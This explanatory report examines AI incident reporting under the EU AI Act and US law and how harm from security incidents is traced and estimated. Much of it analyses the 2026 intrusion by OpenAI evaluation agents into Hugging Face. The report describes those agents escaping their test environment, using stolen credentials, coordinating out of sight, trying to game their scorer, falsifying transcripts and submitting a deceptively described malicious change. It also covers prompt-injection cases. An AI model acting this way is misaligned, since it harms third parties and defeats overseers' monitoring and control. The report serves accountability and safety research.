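The word "indirectly" matters for attacks because they often hurt people through someone else's decision. Suppose an attacker tampers with a hospital's triage software so that it ranks a heart attack as minor, and a nurse who trusts the ranking leaves the patient waiting. The software has indirectly led to the harm. The word "incident" also widens the Act's definition, leaving room for misuse of a tool that works as designed, such as a fraudster's use of voice cloning. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, describes reportable events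 more narrowly, as malfunctions.

*EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide, explains that Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and that the first report can be incomplete. This takes much less evidence than showing that the harm would not have occurred without the AI system, so some reported incidents will turn out to have had other causes. Anyone who uses report counts to measure harm from AI would need to exclude those incidents.

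The law is less flexible about the harm itself. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out that all four outcomes require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* says that, under the draft guidance, these infringements are reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. If a hijacked AI agent leaked one patient's medical record, the provider probably wouldn't have to report it under Article 73, even though the patient had lost her privacy.

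The Code of Practice is somewhat broader. Under it, companies should report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). A company that follows the Code would presumably report stolen weights even if no one had misused them yet.

In the American definition, three of the four triggers require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model each count if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third trigger is a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, if the model contributed materially to it. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a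 test designed to provoke such deception.

### Four designs that miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues asked whether rules for escalating incidents cover the ones that matter. They built a framework of eight criteria and applied it to ten incidents, including cyber-espionage, deepfakes and an alleged poison plot. Under the framework, five incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert and three needed no international response. The team judged the cases themselves and did not test the EU and Californian rules, which they criticize mainly from reading the texts. They identify four rule designs that lead to missed incidents.

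The rule that only confirmed harm triggers a report is the most serious problem for security. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, or discover that a thief has copied its weights, but any deaths would happen elsewhere and perhaps months later. The developer can't confirm the harm, and the people who could don't know about the danger. Health authorities solved a similar problem by making some diseases reportable from the first case. Under World Health Organization rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people die.

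One of the ten incidents shows how much a reporting rule based only on actual harm can miss. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but thought a malicious intruder could have raised it to 4 or 5. Their framework produced an alert only because it has a separate criterion for near misses.

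Other rules assess each incident alone. If attackers use prompt injection to steal €40 from each of 50,000 shoppers, no single theft is serious, although the total is €2 million. The EU's rules for digital security in finance, known as DORA, require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. California's definition refers to "a single incident" and has no such provision. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the EU's form for general-purpose models allows companies to group similar incidents, which may reduce the problem under Article 55.

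Some thresholds also can't be tested in practice. A developer can't tell from its logs whether a user's health has suffered "serious harm", because the law sets no measurable cut-off. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are measurable, but so high that a breach could cause documented psychological harm to thousands of users without reaching them. DORA's thresholds are between these extremes and include 100,000 affected clients, an interruption of more than 24 hours and a loss of more than €100,000.

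Finally, laws that require reports of separate events can't capture ongoing harm. Gomez and colleagues mainly have in mind the psychological effects of chatbots, but AI-written scams pose the same problem because they reach people every day, and no particular day counts as the incident. Banks already track fraud losses and flag when they exceed the normal level. AI companies could do the same, though they would first need to agree on what to count and collect enough data to know what is normal.

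*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes a related objection, arguing that the draft guidance for Article 73 assumes one system causes an incident through one event. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations reacted to each other and pushed up prices without any explicit agreement, so investigators couldn't have traced the rise to a fault in any one algorithm. An attacker who feeds false data to several AI systems on a power grid could also cause a blackout for which no single provider seems responsible.

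The objection is strongest when several companies' systems interact, because each provider can reasonably believe that another should report the incident. It is weaker for another of their examples, a state-linked hacking campaign whose attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic could see the whole campaign, and the campaign triggered immediate escalation in Gomez and colleagues' framework. A general-purpose coding tool isn't normally a high-risk system, which is the greater obstacle under Article 73, so any duty to report such a campaign would more likely come from Article 55.

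### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion

The first prominent test of Article 55 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) quotes Commission officials as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had discovered intrusions by its own models, informed them before going public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, Lawfare) concludes that the OpenAI incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

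Whether companies must report an incident depends largely on the AI Act's exemption for research. The Act doesn't apply to the research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* cites Euronews' reporting that experts doubt the Act covers the incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if the escape affects the EU market.

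The official's reading makes sense, because a test that reaches another company's servers is no longer contained, whatever the developer intended. But under the same reading, a similar incident could fall outside the law. If the agents had broken into a company with no customers in Europe, the effect on the EU market would be hard to establish. OpenAI would also have a better claim to the exemption if only an unreleased model had been involved, but Arnold and Llerena write that the agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

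The incident also has to be serious. Arnold and Llerena describe an incident with limited monetary harm and no physical injury, which doesn't fit neatly into the Act's four outcomes. It fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better. If agents escaped and only read public web pages, the escape would reveal the same weakness in the test environment, but a company could reasonably argue that nothing serious had happened.

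Arnold and Llerena found that the intrusion might not be reportable under the American definition. Three of the four triggers require more harm than it caused, so only the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have just used every available means to solve the task and never tried to hide it. The trigger also requires that the test was not designed to provoke the behaviour. This condition is easier to meet, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because the harm was far below the deaths or damage the law describes.

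More broadly, Arnold and Llerena argue that nobody can answer these questions without the facts that a report should supply. A company must decide whether its model was deceptive before the law requires it to provide the evidence. Even then, they write, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that the threshold is also unclear in Europe. Independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026).

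In another case, agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. In The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a named Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI notified the AI Office of this, although Euractiv reported that it hadn't. The spokesperson wouldn't say when OpenAI did so. The takeover happened in the spring, so the date would help to show whether OpenAI reported it "without undue delay".

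### What the Commission asked in November

On 6 November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their incidents. It had previously asked the largest AI companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the new questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

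According to a report that Uuk summarises, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

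Incident counts will be more useful if companies also disclose how many tests they ran. Anthropic, for example, reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems, Hardwareluxx reports. That is about one per 47,000 runs. The true rate may be higher, because the review could have missed some incidents. The figure also understates the rate in the riskiest tests, because it includes runs in which Claude had no internet access or no reason to hack anything.

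### More reports and less candour

A wider duty to report could capture incidents that are now missed, but its effects depend on the rest of the reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, describes seven dimensions of such a system, based partly on nine safety-critical industries in the United States. Three mainly determine which events the system can capture: who submits and receives reports, which types of incident count, and whether hazards and near misses count as well as actual harm. The other four affect how willing people are to report honestly: the system's goal, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters can remain anonymous, and what the recipient does with the reports.

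Aviation suggests that reporting systems can capture most incidents. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. One central system supplies most reports, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff often add details to collisions that someone else has already reported. But AI companies may be less willing to report, because an agent that breaks into another company makes its developer look careless, whereas a bird strike is rarely the pilot's fault.

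Wei and Heim find that incident reporting systems rarely combine learning how to prevent incidents with holding companies accountable for them, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer information. The EU tries to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. But the AI Office, which receives the reports, can also investigate the companies that send them.

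Suppose a developer's agents escape from test environments 100 times a year, and its monitoring detects 80 of these escapes. Under a law that covers only serious harm, it might report two. A new law that covers every escape would require it to report all 80, but would also give it a reason to monitor less carefully. If it cuts back its monitoring and detects only 30, the regulator still receives 15 times as many reports as before, but the developer can no longer learn from 50 escapes that it used to detect.

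Arnold and Llerena warn that when disclosure is purely voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say little. They suggest a broad reporting duty that takes little effort to meet. Companies would report regularly and could anonymise and combine their reports. They would send a short notice first when a fuller account would distract from stopping the incident. Arnold and Llerena also want minimum standards for risk assessment, so that a company can't avoid reporting a problem by not looking for it. Anonymising and combining reports would encourage companies to be frank, but it would also make it harder for researchers to tell whether two reports describe the same incident.

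Employees can report what a company leaves out. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for people who work with providers of general-purpose models, which partly addresses Fernández Ashman and colleagues' criticism that the draft guidance gave whistleblowers no clear route. The AI Office also has a complaints tool for the public, but according to Help Net Security, it requires people to identify themselves and does not cover the obligations of general-purpose model providers, including the duty to report serious incidents. Companies that build products on these models can complain about breaches of those obligations through a separate channel, but a victim such as the owner of the German wiki would need another way to complain.

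## How can harm be traced to a single incident?

To trace harm to one incident, investigators reconstruct the order of events, establish what the intruder read or changed, identify who depended on it, and ask what would have happened to those people without the incident. Mistakes at each step carry into the next. If a hospital can't tell which files an intruder copied, it doesn't know which patients to warn, and nobody can later say whether a patient's stolen identity came from that theft or another.

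### The evidence an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to find the causes of an incident, based on how aviation and other safety-critical industries analyse human error. It divides causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are part of the agent itself, such as its training data or its developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the available tools and the information the agent reads. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not assume that agents think as people do.

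Suppose an AI travel agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends its user's passport number to a stranger. Weak input filtering is a system factor, the malicious page is a contextual factor, and obeying the page is a cognitive error. Separating the three helps because different people can fix them. The developer can improve the filter, and the company that runs the agent can block the page.

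Testing such explanations requires records that outsiders rarely see. An activity log contains the agent's instructions, everything it read, its written reasoning and its actions, each with a timestamp. Investigators also need the exact version of the system and a history of changes to it, in case a recent update introduced the fault. For each tool, they need to know how the agent got access, what it tried to do, and what state the tool was in before and after. The tool's state before and after is the most useful of these for measuring harm, because it shows what the incident changed. Written reasoning is weaker evidence than a record of actions, since a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its behaviour.

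Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to the flaw that let a crafted email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public advisories describe the result but don't show whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. Without the logs, outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft fixed the right problem.

Much of this information is private, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies put a redacted version in the incident report and keep the full logs for investigators who ask. But companies keep logs only for a limited time. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies, and not at all under its agreements with some business customers. An incident discovered after six weeks may therefore be impossible to reconstruct.

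### How the Hugging Face intrusion unfolded

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, has an unusually full public record. Hugging Face first reported it in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the intrusion, published a technical report in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what the agents did and why.

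The intrusion began during an internal OpenAI evaluation that used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents got out of the test environment through a flaw in an internal software server. They then found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in.

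| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs reach the internet, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents control the software server and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
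| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

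Hugging Face's users learned of the intrusion five days after it began, and of its source five days after that. OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, so OpenAI's detection did not shorten this attack. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not yet know of its role in the intrusion and was asking, as a customer, whether its own data was safe.

The companies established the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Together, these matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, although any one of them could conceivably have been.

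Even the length of the intrusion depends on when we count it as starting. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 attacker actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, roughly four and a half days. That period includes the agents' preparations on other organisations' systems. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The shorter period is the better measure of how long customers' data was at risk, but defenders had the whole of the longer period to notice the attack.

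### What the agents reached, and whose it was

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one. They obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the proposal was closed before anything reached the live service. These figures describe the compromise but don't measure how many people lost something.

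The people who depended on these machines included anyone who kept private data on the platform and anyone who downloaded models from it. Some harm to the owners of private data is documented. OpenAI found that agents had read rows from private datasets, downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account, and copied some private material into public repositories, in one case encrypting it first. The known files relate largely to tests of AI hacking skills, so their owners probably lost the secrecy of test material rather than of anyone's medical or financial details.

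Accounts of the harm to users differ. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face said no user data was taken. Shivam's press article *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content accessed was ExploitGym benchmark solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's report also lists private files from another benchmark, CyberGym. Part of the disagreement may be over whether a benchmark solution stored in a customer's account counts as user data. But taken literally, "no user data was taken" is inconsistent with the download that OpenAI describes.

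The agents reached other organisations too. They took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. They also used somebody's account on a file-storage service that OpenAI doesn't name. Neither the program's owner nor the account's owner had given permission, but OpenAI found no evidence that the storage company's own systems or data were affected, and Modal said its platform was not compromised.

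Hugging Face itself certainly suffered losses, but nobody has published their monetary value. SANS reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Staff worked around the clock with help from outside forensic specialists, and the company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. If, hypothetically, 10,000 users had each spent 15 minutes replacing tokens, they would have lost 2,500 hours in total, even if nobody ever used a stolen token.

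### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

On 16 July Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and applications, and that it had verified its published software packages as clean. The claim about packages is stronger because verifying a package requires checking it. Finding no evidence of tampering could mean that investigators checked every model, or only that they found nothing suspicious where they looked.

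A search that finds no harm is more reassuring if it was likely to find any harm that occurred. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that an intruder copied customer records. If a search of their logs had a 90% chance of detecting any copying but found none, the chance that copying occurred falls to about 9%. If the search had a 20% chance of detecting it, the chance falls only to about 44%. In both cases, the investigators could truthfully say they found no evidence of copying.

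The Hugging Face logs were good but incomplete. The company counted only the actions it was "able to recover", and it decoded most but not all of the encrypted material. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents may have been able to alter a package even if no unauthorised package was released, and that some data may have been extracted even if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction.

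At least one outsider obtained stolen files. In *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, a threat-intelligence company describes how its automatic monitoring catalogued 544 objects in two public repositories that the agents were using for storage. The company retrieved 510 of them, including files taken from Hugging Face with their contents largely intact. It has a commercial interest in publicising its find, but anyone else watching those repositories could have retrieved the files too. The uploads it catalogued span less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

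Establishing whether anybody misused the files is much harder. Someone who copied a credential might try it months later, and the victim might never connect the two events. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, which makes this kind of misuse unlikely, but it can't make private data secret again after a stranger has read it.

Statements made early in an investigation need particular care because they may be incomplete. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer or partner data. A researcher who entered the case in a database that day would have recorded access to "internal datasets" and no known harm to customers. By the end of August, the researcher would have had to add private customer files, public copies of some of them, and victims at two other organisations.

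### Why it happened, and what would have happened otherwise

Ezell and colleagues' categories fit the intrusion well. One system factor was that OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research prototype, to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed the training runs and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for probing its surroundings when the expected tools didn't work, and that it did this more often as training went on.

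The most important contextual factor was that many tasks may have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, where they planned the attack. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks drove the agents to the board, because harder tasks also kept them working longer, and OpenAI found that longer work made them more likely to join. But both explanations involve tasks that the agents couldn't finish.

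Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They did not submit these answers because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. If the agents had submitted the answers, they would probably have passed and had much less reason to attack anyone.

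OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference affects prevention, because keeping solutions off the internet would remove the motive OpenAI describes but would still leave agents a reason to break in for information about the scorer.

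Without these agents, the private files would presumably have stayed private that weekend. But the exposed credentials and the flaws in Hugging Face's systems already existed, and a criminal could have found them later and done worse. Hugging Face has since closed the routes the agents used. A full estimate of the incident's net harm would subtract whatever harm those repairs prevented, but nobody can observe that.

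It is easier to ask whether OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by acting on its earlier warnings. A short pause would probably not have been enough. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI withdrew credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and stopped its cybersecurity tests until 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and by the night of 9 July they were exploiting a different flaw in the same server. Removing the shared server from the test environment, as OpenAI did after 20 July, would have closed this route, but it might have seemed drastic in June, when OpenAI was the only known victim.

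Ideally, investigators would settle such questions by rerunning the events with one thing changed. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators access to the same model version for this purpose. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI later ran its own test of how its production safeguards would have affected the agents' behaviour.

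### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. From these they estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

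OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These did not include the extent of the compromise, so the investigation did not independently check the 41 machines, the four repositories or the harm to users. It also did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its internal investigation. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the behaviour it found in training in May and the agents' later break-in to its own infrastructure. Nearly all of the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

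The agents had developed a way to falsify transcripts by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. That figure counts transcripts with at least one faked entry, and most transcripts are extremely long, so it doesn't mean that 7% of the evidence was fabricated. All the faked entries that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. In one, a command that should have displayed "REAL" displayed "SPOOFTEST" instead.

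The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the software that searched for faked entries missed several known cases. A more skilful fake might also leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues think such fakes are unlikely, since they would have expected to see some attempts that were better than the crude experiments but still detectable. The agents' reasoning that they read was about deceiving the automated scorer, not human investigators.

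Missing records also make harm harder to trace. To estimate how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest disappeared when the agents' test environments reset themselves. A gap of this size hardly affects the estimate that about 700 agents took part, but it could matter a great deal to a customer if the missing records included the only copy of that customer's file.

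The investigators also had so much text to read that they had to delegate most of it to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits supplied by OpenAI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive.

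OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editorial decisions. Their access was still far better than most outside researchers get. Their early drafts relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They couldn't see what most of the agents on the board had been doing until the third visit, when OpenAI supplied a broader set.

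### Losses through deployed systems

When a deployed product is attacked, other companies may already depend on it. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on business websites. To save information from these conversations, it holds access tokens (digital keys) to its customers' other software, such as their Salesforce databases. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those databases. Google's threat intelligence team dated the copying to 8–18 August and estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

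Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the organisations whose data the attackers copied. The data included the text of support requests, in which Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own access tokens in the text, saw no suspicious use of them, and replaced them all. Counting only Salesloft's losses would have left out both Cloudflare and the customers who had written to it.

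Each step in this chain added a delay. Salesloft said the attackers had been in its code-hosting account from March to June, months before they used the tokens. According to Cloudflare, its data was stolen on 12–17 August, it learned of the theft on 23 August, and it told its customers on 2 September. A password that a customer had pasted into a support request might have been exposed for three weeks before the customer heard that it needed changing.

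The Drift case also offers a rough counterfactual. Okta, which sells login software, reported that the same attackers tried to access its Salesforce database with the same kind of stolen token but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta is a security company and may have been better protected in other ways, but its explanation is specific and plausible.

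Drift is a doubtful case of AI harm under Hoffmann and Frase's counterfactual test, because an ordinary contact form with the same access would have exposed the same data. The attackers stole the chat agent's keys and did not need to trick the agent. Drift is still a security incident involving an AI product, and customers who give an agent broad access to their data face this risk no matter how well the model resists manipulation.

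The loss of 55.5 ether through the AIXBT trading agent is far easier to count. The public record of cryptocurrency transfers shows the amount and the time, and without the transfer the wallet would have held 55.5 ether more. That ether was worth a little over $100,000 on the day of the transfer in March 2025. Its dollar value changes with the market, so a database should record the date of the price it uses.

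The same public record does not show how the attacker got into the agent's dashboard, or whether the agent could have refused the order. An investigator would need AIXBT's access logs and the agent's activity log to find out.

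## How can the average effect of security incidents on people be estimated?

Investigators can trace a loss to one incident when it does identifiable harm to a particular victim, such as emptying their wallet, but not when it slightly raises a risk that people already faced. Normally, about three in every 100 hospital patients on Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers people over 65, die in hospital. If an attack on a hospital's computers raises that to four, a doctor who reads the four patients' charts will see that all of them were seriously ill, but not which one would have lived without the attack.

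The harm can also be spread too thinly for any one hospital to notice. SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate that ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays, killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. At least 74 such attacks hit American hospitals in those years, so the average attack killed less than one Medicare patient.

Case reports can still show what kinds of harm occur. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 316 harms, including failed radiotherapy machines and lost fetal monitoring, from 59 studies and from Reddit posts. They couldn't combine the studies into one estimate because some measured survival, some counted cancelled appointments and others described personal experiences. Staff also struggle to report harm when an attack takes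 the reporting system offline. To estimate the average harm from attacks, researchers need to compare people exposed to them with similar people who weren't.

### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change among exposed people and subtracts the change among unexposed people over the same period:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

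Suppose an attacker disables an AI tool that warns nurses about sepsis at ten hospitals, while ten others use a different tool. These figures are invented:

| | Deaths per 1,000 patients, month before | Deaths per 1,000 patients, month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked hospitals | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Other hospitals | 26 | 31 | +5 |

The estimated effect is 12 − 5, or 7 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Looking only at the attacked hospitals would give 12, which is too high because a flu season raised deaths everywhere. Comparing the two groups only after the attack would give 11, which is too high because the attacked hospitals already had more deaths.

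The main assumption is that deaths would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the attack. If flu was worse in the attacked hospitals' cities and would have added nine deaths there instead of five, the attack caused only three. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the attack, so researchers check whether deaths in the two groups followed similar trends before it. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

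The attack must also not affect the comparison group. If the attacked hospitals send their ambulances to the other ten and deaths rise there too, the subtraction underestimates the harm.

### Deaths in hospitals under attack

The best evidence concerns ransomware, not AI. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked data on hospital attacks to Medicare claims. In an earlier working paper with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They compared these hospitals with others in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's local market, which were unlikely to receive diverted ambulances. As a check, they also compared them with hospitals that were attacked more than five weeks later.

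In the first week of an attack, emergency, inpatient and outpatient volume fell by 17–25%, and ambulance arrivals fell by 26%. Volume recovered within about three weeks. Outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%, which fits accounts of doctors who couldn't open X-rays or CT scans.

Deaths are harder to study because a hospital under attack turns some patients away. If it turned away the mildest cases, its death rate would rise even if nobody's care got worse. So the researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, and compared them with patients who had left during the previous five weeks. People still in hospital tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, but this is also true at the comparison hospitals, so the subtraction should remove the difference.

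The table gives the estimated rise in deaths in hospital, in percentage points. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Version | Comparison hospitals | Rise | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper | Same state | 0.77 | −0.05 to 1.59 |
| Working paper | Attacked later | 1.23 | 0.31 to 2.15 |
| Published | Matched, same state | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 |
| Published | Attacked later | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 |

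According to the published figures, about 13 or 14 more patients died in hospital for every 1,000 who were there when an attack began. That is an increase of more than a third, though the ranges around these estimates run from 4 to 23 additional deaths per 1,000.

Several checks support the result. Neprash and colleagues found that none of ten hospital characteristics, including the previous week's death rate, significantly predicted when in the year an attack came. Adjusting for patients' age, illness and treatment changed the estimate only slightly, from 1.18 to 1.27 points. In the working paper, the effect was also larger (1.28 to 1.87 points) in the 31 attacks that reportedly diverted ambulances or delayed planned care, as we would expect if disrupted care was killing people. The working paper's estimate was higher for Black patients, at about 2.2 points, but the paper doesn't establish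 why.

When Neprash and colleagues left out two large attacks that hit several hospitals at once, the first published estimate fell only to 1.15 points, but its range just included zero. A more serious weakness is that the working paper found no clear increase in deaths within 30 days. Its main estimate was 0.17 points, with a range from −0.83 to 1.17.

Attacks may therefore have partly changed where people died. If a hospital can't send a dying patient's records to a hospice, the patient may stay and die on the ward, which adds a hospital death without shortening anyone's life. But the 30-day range is wide enough to include a substantial number of extra deaths. The evidence that more patients die in hospital during attacks is fairly strong, but the number of lives lost is much less certain.

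### What other attacks show

Other studies have also found that attacks disrupt care. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) examined attacks in California from 2014 to 2020. Emergency visits and admissions at the attacked hospitals fell by more than 8% in the first week and more than 16% in the second, according to Healthcare Dive. The sample was small, with eight attacks and 15 hospitals.

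*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* found that admissions fell by similar amounts at rural (14.7%) and urban (16.9%) hospitals in the first week of an attack. It used Medicare claims from 2016 to 2021, as *Hacked to Pieces?* did, so it doesn't independently confirm that paper's findings. In July, McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, announced that Neprash is leading a further study of rural and safety-net hospitals.

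*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared National Health Service hospital trusts in England that were infected in the 2017 attack with trusts that were not. It found no increase in deaths. Admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6%, and the trusts cancelled around 13,500 outpatient appointments. A researcher stopped the software from spreading on the day it struck, so the disruption was shorter than in many ransomware attacks.

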